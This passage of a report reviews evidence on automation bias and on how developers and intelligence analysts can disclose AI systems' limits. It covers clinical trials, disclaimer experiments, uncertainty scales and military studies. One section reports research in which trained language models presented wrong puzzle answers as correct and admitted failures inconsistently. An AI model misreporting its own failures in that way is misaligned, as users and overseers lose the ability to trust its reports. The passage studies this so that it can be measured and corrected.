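The cited sources also did not reliably help physicians spot the errors. Physicians gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong, and in 15 of those cases they had judged that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer. When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians might also have changed some of their answers without any AI.

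In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that doctors reach their own conclusion before looking at the AI's, and calls this the cheapest protection available. It may well help, but the physicians in the dermatology study had to do this and still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

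### What written cases and planted errors cannot show

None of the trials that isolated the effect of wrong advice involved decisions about real patients' care. A vignette comes with the relevant facts already selected. A doctor on a ward has to find them, but can also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day, and these steps would have corrected some of the wrong diagnoses in the trials. Doctors in hospitals also work under more time pressure than the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, who had more than 12 minutes per case. Rohan Khera and co-authors, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, expected time pressure to make automation bias more harmful. The trials could therefore overstate or understate the harm in practice.

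The researchers also made the AI advice wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. It was wrong in half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues gave to one group, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used. Doctors who see frequent errors may become suspicious, while those who have seen 200 correct answers in a row may stop checking. A single session also can't show whether doctors learn a product's weaknesses after months of use.

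Another drawback of planted errors is that their effect depends on how convincing the researchers made them. Doctors would all reject an absurd suggestion but might all accept a very subtle one. The studies that used an AI system's own errors are more realistic in this respect, but they contain few such errors, and the systems are now dated. A newer model will probably be wrong less often, which reduces *e*, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would increase *h*.

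A hospital can therefore use these trials as evidence that *h* is often large, even among trained and experienced doctors. It can't get *e* from them. For that, it needs the developer's test results, broken down by type of case, and a check on its own records.

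## Experiments on how a limit is stated and whether reliance changes

The physicians in the Pakistani trial knew that language models make mistakes, but nobody had told them which mistakes to expect. A developer that has measured a weakness could tell them, but would have to decide what to say, how to phrase it and when to show it. Researchers have compared some of these choices. Many of their studies measured trust, which is what people say about a system in a questionnaire, while others measured reliance, which is how often people act on its output. A disclosure can change one without changing the other, and only reliance affects patients.

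### Two studies of trust from 2026

Ventura and colleagues asked 418 British adults to assess an AI system that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

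The introduction to the system came in five versions. One had no example predictions, and three had examples in which the system was confident, unsure, or one of each. The fifth included the mixed examples and also warned of a limitation, that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the lesion was the same.

Examples alone had little effect, whether the system was confident in them or unsure. Participants who read about the limitation rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, but their scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. It is also unclear whether the disclosure made the ratings more accurate. When the researchers compared trust ratings and accuracy estimates with six measures of the system's performance, these two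 groups differed on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

The photographs that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the system's performance, and the introductions explained about 3% more. Participants did not get better at judging the system over the 15 cases. None of them had to make a decision, so the study can't show whether the disclosure would have changed one. The disclosed limitation was also hard to use, because a person looking at one photograph can't tell whether a slightly brighter copy would have produced a different score.

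*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual disclaimer with much more detailed warnings. In the experiment, 500 US adults read five scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the answer. Some sets covered the risks of language models in general, and others covered risks in health. Some sets also explained how the models produce text.

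The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. People who saw the cards had an average confidence of 3.85, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

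In an exploratory analysis, the cards raised this confidence among people who already understood language models and lowered it among those who dislike analytical thinking. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One participant concluded that AI can't be trusted at all.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models were the most confident. The more serious problem is that the study didn't measure decisions, and the dermatology experiment suggested that a general fall in trust can do more harm than good.

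### General messages and what people do

Everyone in the comparison group saw the disclaimer, so Zhou and colleagues could not measure the effect of the disclaimer by itself. They cite earlier research in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, though the effect varied with the task and the user. They also cite a study in which a certification label raised people's trust in a system before they had used it and made them less vigilant.

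*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general message changes behaviour. In the experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Most participants first watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video.

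People who had watched no video gave the same answer as Theta 75.8% of the time. With a video, the figure was between 74.4% and 76.6%, so the message made almost no difference overall. The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when its response contradicted itself (57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants).

The video therefore seems to have made people more alert to an error they could see on the screen. But most participants couldn't recognise a wrong answer that was internally consistent. They agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones. This is only an indirect test of a disclaimer, because the videos were not warnings about errors.

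### Overall accuracy figures

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a machine's predictions to help them detect deceptive text. They trusted the predictions more when they were told the machine's accuracy than when they were given no figure, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Explaining the 50% as a frequency, such as 5 right answers in every 10, almost removed this effect. A bare percentage may reassure people because it sounds as if somebody has tested the machine. A developer should therefore express an error rate as a count.

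People also learn about accuracy from their own experience. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured reliance by how often participants revised their own predictions to match the model's, and also asked participants how much they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy had an effect, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what participants observed. Ventura and colleagues, summarising this and later research, write that observed accuracy often outweighs stated accuracy.

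This is reassuring if a product is generally worse than its developer claims, because users will eventually notice. It is much less reassuring if a limit affects few cases. Suppose one image in 50 is taken on a portable machine and shows a small fracture, and the software misses a third of these fractures. It then makes this error once in 150 images. A radiologist who has read 100 images has about an even chance of never having met the error, and one who has met it may not have recognised it. The radiologist will learn from experience that the software is very accurate, so the developer has to disclose the exception.

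### Saying where the system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this kind of disclosure in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, sort satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that they believed was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help, plus notes beside the types of case the system handled badly. For example, they might read that the system was right on only 20% of such cases. The researchers scripted the system's answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 3 of the 10 cases from its weak groups.

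People who had the AI and the notes scored about 14 percentage points higher on the reviews and 8 points higher on the birds than people who worked alone. They did no better on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. The AI without notes produced no significant gain on any task. But the difference between having the AI with and without the notes was not significant either, so this is fairly weak evidence that the notes caused the gain.

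The AI often confused two species of woodpecker, and people who followed it did worse on these birds than people who worked alone. The notes eliminated this loss. In the fake-review task, the notes did not help with the reviews the AI judged poorly, which were very short or had many exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it.

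The note stated the error rate but left participants to work out what to do about it, which they could have done with simple arithmetic. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of some type of review, the opposite answer is right on 80%. A participant who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the other ten would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, compared with 73% for following it every time.

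The improvement on the reviews came mainly from the ordinary cases, where participants with the notes relied on the AI more. Admitting a specific weakness seems to have encouraged people to use the system where it worked well, rather than putting them off as vendors may fear. Participants' ratings of trust did not change, so measuring only trust would not have revealed the notes' effect.

### Training people on the weak spots

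A developer can also explain the AI's weak spots before anyone starts work. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), participants mainly had to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first recorded how 25 people performed with and without an AI system. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar images where people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. New participants studied these descriptions before they began. Other versions of the experiment showed advice beside each image on whether to use or ignore the AI.

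The researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, training and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

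Training raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only significant improvement over people who had the AI without training. Trained participants also worked faster and chose the AI's answer for 26% of images instead of 17%, so learning about a system's weaknesses again led people to use it more.

An alternative course based on the AI's errors, without regard to how people used the AI, did not produce a significant gain. That course also left out part of the lesson, so the two courses differed in more than one way. But it makes sense that the most valuable weaknesses to disclose are those users would otherwise misjudge. If everyone already ignores the AI on very dark images, for example, a warning about those images won't change how they use it.

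On the exam questions, training had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was so much better than the participants that they had little to add, and because GPT-3.5 sometimes expressed doubt in its explanations. On-screen advice alone added 6 seconds per question and lowered accuracy by 5 points, though this drop could be due to chance. On-screen messages of the kind the FDA recommends can therefore slow people down without helping them, so a developer should test them first.

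Users are unlikely to find a system's weak areas without help. In an earlier study by the same team, participants tried to describe these areas themselves, and only half got them right. Those who described them correctly performed significantly better.

### Doubt expressed in the answer

A language model can also express doubt about a particular answer, so that the user sees the warning while reading that answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and they could also consult any other source. For some participants, half of the responses began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", while for others the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

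The first-person phrase made people agree with the system less often and give more correct answers. Most of the gain seems to have come from people rejecting the system's wrong answers. The impersonal version had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. Few results show a change in wording improving decisions as well as opinions.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the system was wrong half the time, so participants lost little by following it less. The researchers also attached the doubt at random to right and wrong answers. With a system that is right 95% of the time, doubt attached this way would mostly lead people to question good answers. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy poorly.

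The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people were willing to rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 4% and 88% is real, and a developer that changes a model's tone can change how much people rely on it without making it any more accurate.

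*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people can tell when a model is likely to be wrong. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only the text. These probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 75% to 78% of comparisons. People who read the models' ordinary explanations could tell the right answer from the wrong one in only 59% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

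The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded sure, fairly sure or unsure. They selected the cases in which the tone matched the hidden probability, to simulate a model that always words its answers this way. People's confidence then matched the models' accuracy much better, but their own answers did not improve. The questions were hard, and when participants rejected a model's answer, their replacements were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they had rejected.

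This probably explains much of the difference from Kim's experiment, where people could look things up. Telling a nurse that an answer is doubtful helps only if the nurse can do something about it, such as calling a pharmacist or repeating a test.

### Making people decide first

A developer can change the order of work instead of describing a weakness. Designs known as cognitive forcing make people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did.

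People tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. A vendor that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may therefore remove the feature that prevents errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the users who most need this help may benefit least.

Deciding first is useful for limits that nobody has discovered, because it does not require the developer to know its system's weaknesses. But it does not replace disclosure, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment also decided first and still abandoned many correct answers.

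### Can a model be relied on to admit failure?

If a model reliably reported its own failures, a developer would have less need to describe them in advance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how stable this reporting is in small language models. The models had to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers are combined to reach a target. Software can check every solution, so the researchers always knew when a model had failed, and they recorded whether it reported the failure.

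Researchers trained the same model 20 times with the same method, changing only random details such as the order of the puzzles. Each model began with some habit of reporting failure, and training rewarded it only for solving puzzles. Depending on the run, the finished models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. In 9% to 28% of failures, they presented a wrong answer as correct.

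Even small differences in rounding were enough to cause this. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, and the rate at which the model admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. This was probably because the reward depended on solving puzzles and not on reporting failures, so the reporting could drift. When the researchers instead trained a model to follow one explicit rule for using a polite phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed it perfectly at the end.

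Feng and colleagues made the admission rate much steadier by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty made the smallest models solve fewer puzzles but helped a larger one solve slightly more. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and were tested on puzzles rather than medical cases, so these rates are not those of a commercial product.

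The result still matters for hospitals that receive regular updates. A new version could be as accurate as the old one but flag far fewer of its errors, and a hospital that tested only accuracy would not notice. A developer that presents a model's expressions of doubt as a safeguard should remeasure them for every version. It still has to disclose the failures the model does not flag.

### What drug warnings did to decisions

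Most participants in these experiments were lay people who worked alone for a short time and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. None of the studies tested whether a hospital committee, an army or an intelligence agency would change how it used a system. Warnings about medicines provide better evidence about professionals, because researchers can track what doctors prescribe.

The best-tested format is the drug facts box, a table that shows how many people a drug helps and harms alongside the figures for a placebo or another drug. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of it in 2009. In one, participants chose between two heartburn drugs. The more effective drug was the choice of 68% of those who had the boxes, compared with 31% of those who had the usual small print from advertisements. This was a hypothetical choice by lay people, but it shows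 that the same facts can lead to different choices when people can compare the numbers.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for general-purpose language models, because people can ask a chatbot anything and so nobody can count how often it causes harm. This objection is fair for chatbots, but software that looks for fractures has one main task, and its developer can count the misses. In this respect, most products that hospitals buy for a specific purpose are more like a drug than a chatbot.

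A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest warning on a prescription drug, printed inside a black border on the label. In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the FDA issued boxed warnings and other safety messages. When the agency advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, monitoring rose only slightly and briefly, but use of the drug generally fell. Doctors apparently found it easier to stop prescribing than to add a test. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing for other groups too.

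Antidepressants are the best-known example. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that they could increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents, and then required a boxed warning. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that, in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was about 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and about 15% below it among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not concern. The study had no comparison group, so other events may have contributed.

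Professionals respond to warnings, but they often apply them more broadly than the developer intended. If a developer discloses that its sepsis alert performs poorly in children, some hospitals may stop trusting it for adults as well. The developer should therefore also state where the system still works.

### Rewriting a vague limitation

Suppose the manual for the fracture-reading software contains this sentence: "Performance may vary with image quality and equipment." It is true of any such product, and a radiologist can do nothing with it. Suppose also that the developer has tested the software on 300 small fractures imaged with portable machines and 300 imaged with fixed ones. It missed 100 of the first group and 15 of the second. The developer could write:

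> On images from portable X-ray machines, this software misses about 1 small fracture in 3 (100 of 300 in our tests). On images from fixed machines, it misses about 1 in 20 (15 of 300). If the image is labelled "portable" and the software has marked nothing, do not treat this as a sign that there is no fracture. Read the whole image as you would without the software. If you see no fracture but the patient's symptoms still suggest one, repeat the X-ray on a fixed machine.

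The statement begins with the task so that radiologists know which images it concerns. It gives the error rate as a count, which people seem to interpret more sensibly than a bare percentage. The sign to watch for is a portable image with no marks, since the danger here is an omission. The instructions give the radiologist something to do, which the notes on fake reviews did not. The last sentence is meant to keep radiologists from applying the warning to images that the software reads well.

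Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious problems. The software version and the confidence interval (about 28% to 39% for the portable images) therefore belong in a separate document for the purchasing committee. If the software can recognise a portable image, the developer should also consider blocking the analysis, in line with the safety engineers' ranking.

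Nobody has tested this wording, but a developer could do so fairly cheaply by giving half of a group of radiologists the old sentence and half the new one, and asking them all to read the same mixture of portable and fixed images with the software's marks. It should count how many of the software's missed fractures each group finds on the portable images, and how many correct marks each group rejects on the fixed ones. More rejections with the new sentence than with the old one would mean that the warning had also made radiologists doubt the software on images it doesn't cover.

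## AI-assisted intelligence: the Alan Turing Institute's study of decision-makers

A radiologist can read a warning about portable X-ray machines while looking at the image it concerns, but in intelligence work the decision-maker may never see the AI system's output. An analyst combines it with other information and writes an assessment, and a minister reads the summary. A warning about the system can be left out at either step. In 2023 two British intelligence bodies commissioned a study of what ministers and senior officials need to know.

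### How the researchers studied it

The two bodies were the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for government leaders, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the results in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024).

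Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other government officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the output of a fictional but technically plausible AI system.

The exercise involved few people and a single scenario, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them. The researchers also did not compare officials who received a warning with officials who did not. The results therefore show what officials said they needed, but not which disclosures would have changed their decisions. The sponsors also favoured using AI. In a joint foreword, the head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee argued that without it their analysts risked "drowning in data".

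### What the officials trusted

The officials questioned AI-based findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. They would use an AI finding to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. They were all uncomfortable with systems whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they trusted a finding more when it agreed with intelligence from other sources that people could interpret.

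The distinction between events and causes is sensible. An analyst can often check whether 500 accounts posted the same message, but to show that a foreign government was behind it, the analyst has to rule out other explanations. The distinction is only a rough guide, though, because a system can also be very bad at identifying things, as the fracture-reading software was with portable images.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the system and how well it had worked. Those with more expertise led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One official, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Technical disclosure can therefore give more influence to those who understand it, who may not be responsible for the decision.

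Most of the people the researchers consulted thought that a final report usually needs to mention only that AI was used. They reasoned that the analyst is responsible for taking the system's error rates into account. One interviewee worried that details about a particular tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and disregard other sources. This concern is reasonable, but telling a minister only that AI was used is no more helpful than telling a doctor that "AI can make mistakes".

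### How intelligence reports express doubt

Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying evidence. In response, the British government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the PHIA's team maintains standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts.

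Analysts in Britain and the United States express likelihood with fixed sets of phrases. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British scale. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies.

| British phrase | Approximate probability | American phrase | Probability |
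|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. The UK Government says analysts use words because numbers could make a judgement look too precise, even though most judgements do not rest on quantitative data.

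Analysts separately state their confidence in the estimate, meaning how well supported it is. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst with one untested informant may think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that estimate, because the next report could easily change it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

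The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The US National Intelligence University reports that senior readers had found this combination confusing. A phrase such as "likely, with low confidence" could easily sound like "not very likely".

### What readers think the words mean

A fixed scale works only if readers interpret the phrases as the scale defines them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested this with professional analysts. They asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched each of eight phrases. They built a new scale from the answers and compared it with the official ones using the judgements of 27 British analysts.

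The British analysts' interpretations fell within the official American ranges 53% of the time and within the British ranges of that period 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the new scale. Terms at the extremes were a particular problem. On average, the Canadians thought "remote chance" best matched a probability of 23%, higher than their figure for "very unlikely" (19%). The American scale defines a remote chance as 1% to 5%, so a reader who shared the Canadians' interpretation would greatly overestimate the danger.

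Britain has since revised its scale, drawing on academic research, but the American ranges are the same as those Ho and colleagues tested.

Publishing a table of definitions doesn't solve the problem. In the same paper, members of the public in Britain and Australia read sentences from a United Nations climate report with the official definitions available, and their interpretations fell within the intended ranges only about a quarter of the time. A 2014 study by David Budescu and other researchers, covering 24 countries, found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence itself. Ho and colleagues recommend this combination, though they note that people can also read a number in different ways, such as taking 60% to mean "at least 60%" or "about 60%".

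### A voice on a noisy line

AI makes the task harder because a report may now depend on the reliability of a tool as well as that of a source. Suppose an agency intercepts a phone call in which a man says that troops will cross the border on Friday, and software identifies the voice as that of a known commander. The software may have picked the wrong man, or the commander may be lying because he expects people to be listening. The analyst has to consider both possibilities, along with everything else the agency knows, to judge how likely an attack is.

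In the developer's tests, 95% of the software's matches were right on clear recordings but only 60% on noisy lines. This call came over a noisy line. The analyst thinks that if the speaker is the commander, there is a 90% chance that he is sincere. A sincere statement from the commander would make the chance of an attack 95%. Otherwise, the analyst would put it at 20%, based on other intelligence. With *t* for the chance that the match is right and *s* for the chance that the commander is sincere:

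chance of attack = *ts* × 0.95 + (1 − *ts*) × 0.20

If the developer has disclosed only the figure for clear recordings, the analyst uses 0.95 for *t* and gets 84%, which is "highly likely" on the British scale. With the correct figure of 0.60, the analyst gets about 60%, or "likely". A minister might move troops in response to the first report and wait for more information after the second.

Hughes and colleagues describe how such figures should be condensed before a report reaches the minister. The analyst starts with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. These become two ratings, one for the system's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and then a single rating of "statistical confidence". The analyst uses that rating to help choose the probability phrase and write the statement of confidence. The final report to the minister may not mention the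 software.

This is less harmful than it sounds if the analyst had the right error rate, because "likely" then already allows for a doubtful voice match. If the developer never disclosed the problem with noisy lines, nobody further along the chain can correct the estimate. So whether analysts can be left to deal with a tool's limits depends on what the developer has told them or what the agency's own tests have found.

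Even a correct estimate can omit information the minister could use. "Moderate confidence" might reflect a doubtful source, too little information or a weak voice match, and each has a different remedy. In this case, a linguist who knows the commander's voice could listen to the recording, but a minister who doesn't know the report depends on software has no reason to ask for that check.

Not mentioning the tool can also make two reports look more independent than they are. Suppose the agency intercepts a second call on the same line, and the software again identifies the speaker as the commander. If it confuses him with another officer who has a similar voice, it may well do so both times. Officials who are reassured when sources agree would then count one error as two pieces of evidence.

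The analyst could avoid these problems in four sentences:

> Troops are likely (about 60%) to cross the border on Friday. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. It depends on software that identified the speaker on a noisy line, and about 4 in 10 of the software's matches on such lines are wrong. A linguist who knows the commander's voice could check the recording today.

Existing rules allow such a statement. The UK Government says analysts should explain the specific source of any remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods. But neither set of rules lists the reliability of software as a separate item. Under the British system, a voice match could count as part of the information or part of the analysis, so an analyst could easily overlook it in both.

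The share of matches that are correct depends on how often the commander's voice appears in the recordings, just as the share of correct sepsis alerts depends on how common sepsis is. The developer should therefore disclose how often the software misses a voice and how often it wrongly reports a match, separately for clear and noisy lines. The agency then has to use those rates to estimate the share of correct matches in its own intercepts, which the developer will probably never be allowed to hear.

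### Do people respond to what they hear about a tool?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a national security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

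People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25% among people with an average background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures are only a rough measure of overconfidence, because some of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one.

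The experiment also included a simple kind of disclosure. Participants were told either that the AI adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still being tested and trained. The more favourable description made people only about 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer. People who had done perfectly in practice rounds responded more, changing their answer about 20% of the time with the well-tested AI and 16% with the one still being tested. Those who had done badly, and so most needed to know whether the advice was good, hardly responded to the description.

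In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

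These figures combine AI and human advisers. The warning that testing was incomplete almost halved the adviser's influence on the cadets but made no real difference to its influence on the public. The cadets were also less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

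The cadets' training in AI and military decisions may have helped, but there are other explanations. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less need of advice. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, by which time many more people had used AI. The descriptions were unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so paying attention to them could not improve anyone's accuracy, though it could in a real agency if the descriptions were true.

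Rejecting a system's correct output can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. A developer that warns too broadly about its system could encourage the same mistake.

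None of these participants were working intelligence analysts. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, propose to fill this gap. They plan to show analysts at four national laboratories AI output that expresses uncertainty in different ways, and ask how they interpret it and whether it would affect their trust. They published this plan in July 2025 and had not yet started the interviews, so it contains no findings.

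Dreslin and Baweja's review of earlier research suggests that the format alone won't solve the problem. In a 2025 study by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues, intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in uncertainty when they read words than when they saw graphics, but they interpreted both inconsistently. Other research they cite suggests that people benefit most from learning why a system is uncertain. That supports mentioning the noisy line as well as the error rate.

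### The recommendations

Hughes and colleagues recommend that PHIA write guidance with standard terms for the limits of AI systems and a threshold for when a report must mention AI. They also want reports to give everyone a plain assessment and provide technical details to those who ask. This would have helped the officials who were confused during the exercise. But people who know little about AI are the least likely to ask for an annex, so any limit that could change the decision belongs in the main text.

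Hughes and colleagues recommend that the body that trains British analysts assess what they need to learn about AI, and that decision-makers and their staff get basic briefings on how AI works and how agencies check it. They say the briefings should build decision-makers' trust, which is the wrong goal if the system is unreliable. Basic briefings might even do some harm, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with an average knowledge of AI followed its advice more than those with the least. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people, so their finding doesn't show what a briefing would do.

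A further proposal, for short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, is more promising because an expert could explain the limits of the particular system behind the report. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary as decision-makers get used to AI-based intelligence. This seems doubtful, because a minister who uses a chatbot every day still has no way of knowing how voice-matching software performs on a noisy line.

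Finally, they recommend a formal accreditation programme. AI systems would have to meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency, and each organisation would check whether a system suited a specific problem. Checking suitability is essential because software that works well on radio broadcasts may fail on phone calls, and accreditation without that check could mislead people. Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which certification raised novices' trust in AI, while experts could see it as superficial marketing and trust the system less.

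Governments have shown little public sign of acting on these ideas. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP, an American research organisation, and ASPI, an Australian one, described both countries' agencies as cautious about AI, partly because legal and policy guidance was unclear. ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on AI, requires each US agency to appoint a chief AI officer. It refers readers to the *Analytic Standards* for bias in analysis, but those standards do not mention AI. It is unclear whether British or US agencies issued guidance in 2026 on documenting the limits of AI tools, and some of their rules may be secret.

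The first principle of the UK Government's AI playbook is that officials should know what AI is and what its limitations are, but the playbook isn't specific to intelligence. The analytical standards that PHIA (2025) published eleven months after the CETaS study do not mention AI. They tell analysts to record the methods they use, but let them decide whether to mention those methods in the report. An analyst could therefore note the voice-matching software in the file, leave it out of the minister's summary, and still comply with that rule.

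## AI advice in military and business planning

Even an honest developer may have no error rate to disclose for an AI system that gives planning advice. A headquarters planning an airstrike or a board planning a takeover carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have turned out, so nobody can count bad plans the way a developer can count how often voice-matching software misidentifies a speaker.

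### Why planning advice rarely has an error rate

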